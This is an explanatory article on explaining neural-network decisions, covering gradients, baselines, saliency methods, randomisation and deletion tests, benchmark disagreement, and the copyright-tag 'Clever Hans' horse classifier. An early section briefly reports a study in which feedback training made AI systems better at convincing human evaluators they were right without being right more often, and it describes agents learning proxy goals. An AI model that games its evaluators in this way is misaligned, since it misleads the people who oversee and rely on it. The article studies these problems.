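# Explaining neural-network decisions: attribution, feature visualisation and the inference of learned objectives

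## What it means to explain a network's decision

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers adjusted during training rather than on rules written by a programmer. These networks sort photographs, read X-rays, score loan applications and write text. They produce an output without an explanation, and inspecting the numbers seldom provides one, because a large network has billions of them. The field that tries to explain these outputs is called explainable AI or interpretability, and many researchers use the terms interchangeably. Its tools include heat maps that mark the influential parts of an image, synthetic pictures that strongly activate one part of a network, and experiments that test what goal a trained system pursues.

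### Weights, units and gradients

A network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns one or more numbers, such as a score for "bird". It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum. One common rule, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The first layer works on the input, the next layer on the first layer's results, and so on up to the output. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments, each meant to improve a chosen quantity called the training objective, which is usually an error to reduce or a reward to increase. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the values that the units produce, called activations, change with every input.

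Many explanation methods start from the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each input number changes slightly. Take a lender's model with two inputs and no layers at all:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂

Here x₁ is income and x₂ is debt. Raising income by 0.1 increases the score by 0.3, and raising debt by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2. The gradient is (3, −2) for every applicant.

The weights, 3 for income and −2 for debt, don't yet explain any particular score. An applicant with income 2 and debt 4 scores 3×2 − 2×4 = −2. How much income and debt each contributed to that score depends on the reference input, called the baseline. Compared with an applicant who has no income and no debt, income contributed +6 and debt −8, which add up to −2. Compared with an average applicant with income 3 and debt 1, who scores 7, income contributed 3×(2 − 3) = −3 and debt −2×(4 − 1) = −6. These add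 up to −9, the change from 7 to −2. Income therefore counts for the applicant under the first baseline and against them under the second, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Both sets of contributions satisfy completeness, which means they add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* warns that the choice of baseline also has a big effect on explanations of image classifiers.

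A real network is non-linear, so its gradient varies from one input to the next and describes only the effect of small changes around each input. A ReLU unit that outputs zero, for example, has a gradient of zero, even if a larger change to the input would make its output positive.

### Three different questions

Someone who asks why a network did something may want to know which parts of the input produced the output, and attribution methods address that question. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes the common format, in which a method takes an input of n numbers and returns n scores, one for each number's influence on the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map. Some methods get the scores by altering the input and observing how the output changes, others by computing some form of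 gradient.

Another person may want to know what a unit inside the network responds to in general. *Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes this from attribution. Feature visualisation generates examples that show what a network, or a part of it, responds to. These examples may show that a unit responds to floppy ears, but they do not show whether floppy ears decided the label on a given photograph.

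The remaining question is what goal the system pursues. Engineers write down the training objective, but not what the trained system ends up doing with its abilities. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward in every training maze, so the reward cannot favour one goal over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two goals would lead the agent to different places. A heat map from a training maze would be little help in telling which goal the agent had learned, because the door and the red object occupy the same pixels.

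Researchers call the bad outcome goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) likewise defines the risk as a proxy goal that rewards similar behaviour in training but not in new environments, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) extends the point to any training environment that is ambiguous between goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separately lists goal misspecification, in which the training objective is badly chosen. It describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. The fault there lay in what the feedback rewarded, whereas the agent in the red-door maze can go wrong even though its reward is sound.

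One would like to infer a trained system's effective objective, which is the goal that best predicts what it does, including in situations unlike its training. Hubinger and colleagues use a closely related term, "behavioral objective", and point out that the notion becomes trivial if applied without care, since even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving exactly like a bottle cap. That goal fits the cap perfectly but is useless. An effective objective is worth stating only if it is much shorter than a list of the behaviour and predicts new cases correctly. Even then, a good fit does not prove that the network contains a representation of the goal and plans towards it. Hubinger and colleagues treat that as a fact about internal structure, which input-output behaviour alone cannot settle.

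### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Most later work uses this distinction.

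An explanation can most easily be plausible without being faithful when a second model writes it, having learned from explanations that people wrote, because it will sound human whatever the first model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful account of the grounds. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, add more ordinary cases. A clinician may check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A developer may look for the misleading cue behind an error, and an unfaithful explanation leads them to fix the wrong thing. In the United States, a creditor that refuses a loan must by law state the principal reasons, and those must be the reasons on which the model's decision was based.

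An explanation can help users make better decisions without showing how the network made its own. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight was random.

### Why there is no answer key, and what an intervention supplies

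Checking whether an explanation is correct requires knowing how the network reached its decision, and nobody knows this for a network trained on real data. Human judgement cannot fill the gap because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Comparing the explanation with a hand-drawn outline of the object, such as a bird in a photograph, does not help either. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that the model may have based its answer on the background, in which case a map that highlights the background might be the faithful one.

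Attribution methods disagree too much for a majority of them to establish what a network used. Deng and colleagues show that nine popular methods produce clearly different maps for the same photograph of a bird. In *Saliency Maps*, a network correctly labels a bowl of ramen "soup bowl". One method marks the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while another marks the egg and the upper part of the bowl, and the network could have used either set of regions.

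Researchers can test an explanation by changing an input or an internal value and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If a heat map marks certain words as decisive, deleting them should change the output. Researchers can measure this effect instead of judging the explanation by how plausible it looks. For several reasons, though, such tests only partly establish whether an explanation is correct.

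There is more than one sensible way to test an explanation by deleting parts of the input. Suppose a network scores a film review 0.9 for "positive" if it contains "superb" or "moving" or both, and 0.2 if it contains neither. A review contains both words, and the explanation names only "superb". If we keep "superb" and delete the rest, the score stays at 0.9, so the explanation fully passes the test of sufficiency. If we delete only "superb", the score also stays at 0.9, so the explanation completely fails the test of comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the requirement of faithfulness leaves some choices open, and whoever runs the test has to justify those choices for the use at hand.

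An altered input may be unlike anything the network saw in training, in which case the network's response is weak evidence of how it normally operates. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model was trained on inputs altered in that way.

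In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) tried to meet that condition with artificial data. They started with computer-generated birds made of a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and left a part out of some training pictures so that incomplete birds would not be unusual inputs. The true importance of the wings, for example, is the model's output for the whole bird minus its output for the bird without wings. None of the nine methods they tested, across pictures, time series and tables, consistently matched the true importance values. On bird silhouettes, the best similarity score was 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match.

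The plain gradient scored 0.98 on tables of three numbers because the answer key measured almost the same thing. The key was the change in output when one input dropped by a hundredth of its range, which is very nearly the definition of a gradient.

Interventions inside a network have similar limits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activations in one layer correlate with refusals, one can conclude that refusal is readable from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that these activations are the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

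### How people use and check the methods

For *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods on a recent project, and tallied what research papers claim to do.

| Survey answer | Share of 34 |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
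| Chose a method because rigorous research backed it | 29.4% |
| Checked explanations against expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Used a quantitative measure of correctness | 35.3% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Had not evaluated faithfulness, or had assumed it | 23.5% |

The last figure combines two answers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' full results: 14.7% had not checked the explanations but expected them to be correct because they matched expectations, and 8.8% had not checked and were unsure. The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, is arguably not much better. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, it measures plausibility, so a map of what a doctor looks at would pass even if the network had used something else. The survey is good evidence that the problem exists but weak evidence of how common it is, because it had only 34 respondents, about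 seven in ten of them academics, and each one moves a figure by about three percentage points.

For the literature count, a language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% formally defined their goal, and 11% included a user study. The team checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The 12% error rate is slightly larger than the two 11% figures, so I would not rely on their exact values, but such errors are far too small to explain the gap between 77% and 11%.

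Srinivas traces the paper to a workshop on applications of explainable AI that several of its authors organised in 2023. In Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, the complaint is that few applications papers arrived even though the workshop asked for them. The group's proposal is that the field put less effort into new methods and more into definitions, required properties, evaluation and use. For authors this comes down to a five-point checklist:

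- a precise definition of what the explanation is for
- claims that some experiment could refute
- a test of faithfulness that fits the stated aim
- a concrete application
- an evaluation with people in the intended setting

Faithfulness is on the list, but Moshkovitz and colleagues do not think it is enough. A faithful explanation of a refused loan is little use to an applicant if it gives no remedy except being younger, which is impossible. They do not ask for a pause on new methods, and they exempt research on network internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding.

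Some researchers object that existing methods are too broken to build foundations on, and that it would be better to drop them and explore. The group calling for foundations replies that these need not be theorems about existing methods, and can be goals and tests for future ones. Others object that quick, unrigorous methods help practitioners now. The group's reply is mostly a promise that firm principles will help more in the long run. In its own survey, 76.5% of respondents found the methods moderately or significantly helpful, which gives the objection some support. The group cautions that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier work found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

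The last objection is that deep learning succeeded even though its theory lagged behind. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could see predictions getting more accurate, and that explainability has no such signal. This is their best argument. Without an answer key or an agreed test, the inventors of a new method that produces different heat maps cannot tell whether it is an improvement or a step back.

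## Gradient heat maps and the test with randomised networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) describes a way to test heat maps without knowing how the network reached its decision. The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers and computed the heat maps again. Random weights contain nothing learned from data, so a heat map that explains what the network learned should look different afterwards. The heat maps from some widely used methods looked almost the same.

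### From the gradient to a heat map

The methods in the test all start from the gradient. For an image x and a class such as "gazelle", the network computes a score S(x). The gradient gives a number ∂S/∂xᵢ for each pixel, and the plain gradient method colours the pixel by that number. A pixel in a colour image has three such numbers, one each for red, green and blue. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual recipe, which takes the largest absolute value of the three. Ignoring the signs makes some sense for photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, though both are evidence for "ball".

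Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. For the lender's model in the previous section, this gives exactly the contributions measured from a baseline of zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that the multiplication has side effects on photographs. If black is encoded as 0, black pixels always score zero, so the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. A sharp edge in the photograph can also produce a sharp edge in the map where the gradient has none.

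*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes how the gradient is calculated. Ordinary backpropagation works backwards from the output, layer by layer. At each ReLU unit, it passes the signal if the unit was active and blocks it if the unit's output was zero. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative signal. Suppose a pixel with value x feeds two active units, whose values are x and 3x, and the class score is x − 3x. The gradient is −2, so brightening the pixel lowers the class score. Guided backpropagation blocks the −1 signal at the 3x unit and passes only the +1 signal through the other unit, so the pixel gets a positive score. The resulting maps are much cleaner than plain gradient maps, but they can't show what counted against a class.

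Plain gradient maps look grainy, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the grain was meaningless. When they changed an image by an amount too small to see, the network's label stayed correct but the gradient at a single pixel still swung widely. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ gradient(x + noise)

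Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best pictures, and using more than about 50 copies changed little. The team had no ground truth to compare against, so they judged the pictures by eye, looking through 200 images to see whether the highlights fell on the object.

Integrated gradients deals with a different weakness, called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU unit:

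f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output therefore rises by 1, and only x could have raised it. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Guided backpropagation also gives 0, because the unit is inactive, and SmoothGrad gives almost 0 unless the noise is strong enough to push x below 1.

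Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the line runs through the points 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line, where 2α is below 1, and 0 for the rest. The integral is therefore 1/2, and the score is (2 − 0) × 1/2 = 1, the full change in output. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness for every input and baseline, but the section on Shapley values covers a proof that complete methods can still mislead. In practice, a computer averages the gradient over 20 to 300 points instead of computing the integral, and the usual baseline for photographs is a black image.

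### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran the largest version of their test on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They randomised the network's weights block by block, starting nearest the output, until no learned weights remained after 17 stages. After each stage they recomputed the heat maps for the same images. They repeated the procedure with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

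They measured the similarity between two maps in three ways. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels by score in each map and compares the rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. They computed it with and without the signs of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch on average level, contrast and whether the values rise and fall together. HOG compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

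The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, a coarser method explained in the section on chest X-rays, passed the test because their maps changed as the team randomised the weights. Guided backpropagation and its hybrid with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the team randomised. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of the network had become random. The unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

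In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues kept the training procedure the same but shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained networks to reproduce more than 95% of these labels, which is possible only by memorising them, and the networks did no better than guessing on new images. If a heat map for a CT scan looked the same after training on random diagnoses, it could not be explaining anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

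The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation map changed visibly this time, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and someone who saw only that map would have found it plausible. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained.

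### Why integrated gradients looked unchanged

An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random and trained networks give similar maps, with rank correlations close to 1 for integrated gradients on MNIST digits. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, traced this result to two choices in the analysis.

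One choice was to include background pixels in the correlation. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and so is the baseline, so the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) makes the scores of those pixels zero whatever the weights are. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. For example, two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of the entries in each are set to zero in the same places. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomised.

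The other choice was to ignore the signs. Consider an image of four pixels with values 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0. Say that the average gradients at the two bright pixels are +1 and −0.5 in the trained network, and −0.7 and +1.1 in a random one. Integrated gradients then gives these scores:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Random network | −0.63 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

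Each bright pixel has opposite signs in the two networks' maps. Without the signs, though, both maps show a bright digit on a dark background, because that pattern comes from the image itself. In the MNIST experiment, the correlation fell to 0 when Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs. They also explained the remaining correlation of 0.4 in the unsigned maps by showing that multiplying an image by two unrelated lists of random numbers gives two maps whose unsigned scores correlate at 0.42.

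Integrated-gradients scores therefore do depend on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues agree, and their main paper reports the signed correlation alongside the unsigned one. They make the same point with a linear model, where each score is the weight times the input's difference from the baseline. They print half that value, which must be a mistake, because the scores would then add up to only half the change in output. With random weights, the result is a noisy copy of the photograph, which is easy to mistake for an explanation in an unsigned map. Sundararajan and Taly accept that the display of such maps needs more work.

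### The likeness to an edge detector

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture, without access to any classifier. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps, especially those of guided backpropagation and its variants.

They explain the similarity with a very small network, which slides one filter of 3×3 weights over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine ReLU units around it are active. In a uniform patch of sky, all nine are in the same state around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout the patch. The pattern of active units changes where the sky meets a roof, and the gradient changes with it. The outline of the roof therefore appears on the map even though the filter is random and untrained. They only guess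 that the same holds for deep networks ("perhaps", they write). There is more theory for guided backpropagation. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) derives that the method partly recovers the input image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decision.

This is a serious problem for anyone who judges heat maps by eye. An edge detector would also produce a map that traces a bird, so a map like that for the label "bird" is weaker evidence than it appears that the network attended to the bird.

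### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a map can stay the same when the network is randomised for reasons unrelated to the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, which is also what a correct map of the trained network would highlight. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfect. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same problem. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both the trained network and the images on which the maps are compared.

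So they built tasks in which the right map would differ from a random network's. In one, they pasted together pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the espresso's group of classes. After they trained a network to about 77% accuracy on the pairs, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon, while the maps for a random network covered both. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to MNIST images and trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. Both methods again highlighted the relevant object.

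This refutes the strongest reading of the 2018 result, that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. However, the evidence consists mostly of example pictures from artificial tasks. It doesn't help someone with an ordinary photograph of one object, for which the maps of a trained and a randomised network may still look alike. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that if both methods pass once the task is fair, the test is too weak to help anyone choose between them.

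Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from the observation that the methods that had looked worst under randomisation did well on a different test. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, blurred each image's 30 highest-scoring regions one after another, and measured how fast the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Several of the team had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, which the next section describes.

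Part of the trouble is the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor, which is the best result a method can get. Plain gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise. Their good marks may therefore owe something to their graininess, and the test can't tell this apart from real sensitivity to the weights.

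Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units are given random weights, and one group is ten times as active as the other. If the strong group's total contribution to a unit in the next layer is positive, the formula that Binder and colleagues derive gives the weak group only about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Some architectures also have skip connections, which copy activity past a layer. When the team randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still strongly correlated, so the network had hardly changed and its explanation should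 hardly change either.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the map. They would use the test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank methods, because a method that scores better than it should is probably just noisier. They seem right to me about ranking, but more recent results show that even a yes-or-no answer depends on the measure used.

### What a pass or a failure establishes

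If a method fails the test, its maps for the trained and random networks are too similar to tell apart, on the images tested and by the measure chosen, so they are no use for debugging that network. Passing shows only that the weights affect the map. A method that drew random dots on the image, using the weights to seed the random-number generator, would also pass.

Several papers from 2026 treat the test as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task at hand. *GeoXplain*, which applies heat maps to a weather-forecasting network, also warns that passing does not establish scientific validity.

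The result of the test can still depend on the similarity measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the test but leaves out SSIM because of the objections by Binder and colleagues. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of an image classifier left one method's maps almost identical by HOG (0.99) and rank correlation (1.00), while SSIM fell to about 0.5. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the model's built-in heat maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the most highly scored tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109 between the two maps, where chance would give 0.10.

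### Deleting the pixels that matter

The other common test that needs no answer key changes the image instead of the network. It ranks the pixels by their heat-map scores, deletes them from the highest down and records how fast the class score falls. If the map is faithful, the class score should fall quickly. The insertion version starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, which should make the class score rise quickly if the map is faithful.

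Unlike randomisation, deletion tests the trained network on its own decision. But an image with deleted pixels differs from the images the network was trained on, and this alone can lower the score, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so only about 13 of the 76 points lost reflect missing information.

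Their remedy is to retrain, and they call it ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each damaged collection.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random deletion.

An artificial example shows why the retraining matters. Hooker and colleagues made data with 16 inputs, of which only 4 carried information, and ranked the inputs in exactly the wrong order. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good. Once they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 uninformative inputs.

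On three sets of photographs, deleting the pixels chosen by the plain gradient, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients reduced accuracy less than deleting pixels at random. SmoothGrad did no better. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random deletion.

ROAR's results do not show that the three basic methods are worse than guessing, because ROAR measures how much a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not which pixels the original network used. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird by its beak alone, and a map correctly marks the beak. If the beaks are deleted, a new network can learn to use the wings instead. Its accuracy hardly drops, so the correct map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one and that redundant inputs can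 hide a map's quality.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a method deletes the outline of a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped gap, which random deletion would not. This could explain how a map does worse than a random choice of pixels.

Blurry maps also have an advantage, probably because using them removes whole regions and leaves no neighbouring pixels from which to fill the gap. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing its own method's maps improved their ROAR result to match the best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, finds a persistent bias towards blurriness both in ROAR and in ROAD, a faster test that tries to remove the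 cue the holes provide, without retraining. This bias may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

### Twenty measures that disagree

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) examined whether these imperfect tests agree on which methods are good. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 attribution methods to photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes, and scores the maps with 20 measures, 11 of them for faithfulness. The table gives some of the faithfulness ranks for image data, where 1 is the best of 17. Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate both measure whether pixels with higher scores have larger effects on the output.

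| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD | Average of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 11 | 11 | 9 | 15 | 13 | 10.7 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 14 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 7.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 7.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 13 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 7.5 |

Guided backpropagation ranks first on two measures and last on another. Its 11 ranks have a standard deviation of 5.3, compared with 4.9 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17, so the measures agree about this method no better than chance. The plain gradient, which passed the randomisation test, has the worst average rank of the four methods.

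Klein and colleagues also formally tested how often the faithfulness measures agreed more than random rankings would. The measures did so in 67% of the combinations of network and image collection for the plain gradient, 33% for integrated gradients and 22% for guided backpropagation. A researcher who uses only one or two measures can therefore get almost any verdict on some methods, by chance or deliberately. In the benchmark, adding SmoothGrad or VarGrad brought no substantial gain in faithfulness, which contradicts ROAR.

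Klein and colleagues advise using many measures and reporting the disagreement along with the average. On that basis they recommend starting with Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, for which the faithfulness measures agreed in every combination. Using many measures protects against one eccentric measure but not against a flaw that many of them share, and several of the 11 work by deleting pixels. The ranks are also only relative, so they can't show whether the best of the 17 methods is faithful enough to rely on, which Klein and colleagues say they did not set out to measure. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) are more pessimistic in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*. They conclude from their own experiments that existing evaluations rest on implicit assumptions and don't compare heat maps fairly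 or meaningfully.

### Robustness and its price

Six of LATEC's measures concern robustness, the requirement that a small change to the image should not change the map much. The usual test adds a little noise to an image and compares the maps. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that this partly measures the network's own sensitivity to noise. A faithful map ought to change if the network changes its answer. In one of their examples, noise that hardly altered the picture made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and slightly more noise raised that to 85%.

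They propose comparing heat maps only between images that look alike and get nearly the same score from the network. They train a small image generator for each picture to produce such images. To test the new measure, they compare well-trained networks with deliberately undertrained ones. On a collection of small colour photographs, an existing robustness measure ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network (83.9% accuracy) and fourth for the undertrained one (56.9%). The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks. This is the desired result if robustness is a property of the method, but a measure that didn't depend on the network at all would also produce it.

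A more robust method can also be less faithful. A method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly robust but explain nothing. In the experiments by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest faithfulness score, while integrated gradients and gradient times input were less robust and more faithful.

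## The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

One of the best-known successes of heat maps is the discovery that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures that researchers used to compare classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a tag at the bottom or bottom left, but nobody noticed for almost a decade. Bach, Montavon and colleagues found the tag with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP (*Analyzing Classifiers*, 2015). Largely the same team returned to the case in a longer study, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019).

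Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was reading the faces of the people who questioned him, and could not answer when he couldn't see a face. Researchers now use his name for models that rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the designers wanted the model to use.

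### Two classifiers with almost the same score

The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, not a neural network. This older design describes many small patches of a picture by the directions of their edges, compares them with 256 typical patches and summarises the differences in a long list of numbers. A weighted sum, like the lender's model in the first section, then turns the list into a score for "horse". The program makes separate summaries for the whole picture, its thirds and its quarters, so the weighted sum can give special weight to whatever appears in the bottom-left quarter.

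Bach and colleagues compared this classifier with a neural network that had first learned from the much larger ImageNet collection. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.45% and the network 81.60%. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above those without. The test pictures came from the same collection as the Fisher vector classifier's training pictures and had the same tags, so relying on the tag did not lower its score.

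For one horse picture, the network's heat map marked the horse and rider, while the other classifier's heat map was concentrated in the bottom-left corner. The team looked closely at that corner and found the copyright tag.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

LRP starts with the score to be explained and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. A unit's share is called its relevance. Each unit passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to the unit's sum.

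Take one neuron with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and 1. The first input contributes 1 × 3 = 3 and the second 2 × 1 = 2, so the output is 5. If this is the network's final score, the neuron's relevance is also 5, and LRP gives 3 to the first input and 2 to the second. If the neuron were deeper in the network and had received a relevance of 10 from the layers above, its inputs would get 6 and 4. An input that feeds several neurons adds up what it gets from each. In symbols, with zᵢⱼ for the contribution of input i to neuron j, the rule is

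Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

The total score stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the network's output. For the single neuron, gradient times input gives the same answer, because the gradient is (3, 1) and the inputs are 1 and 2.

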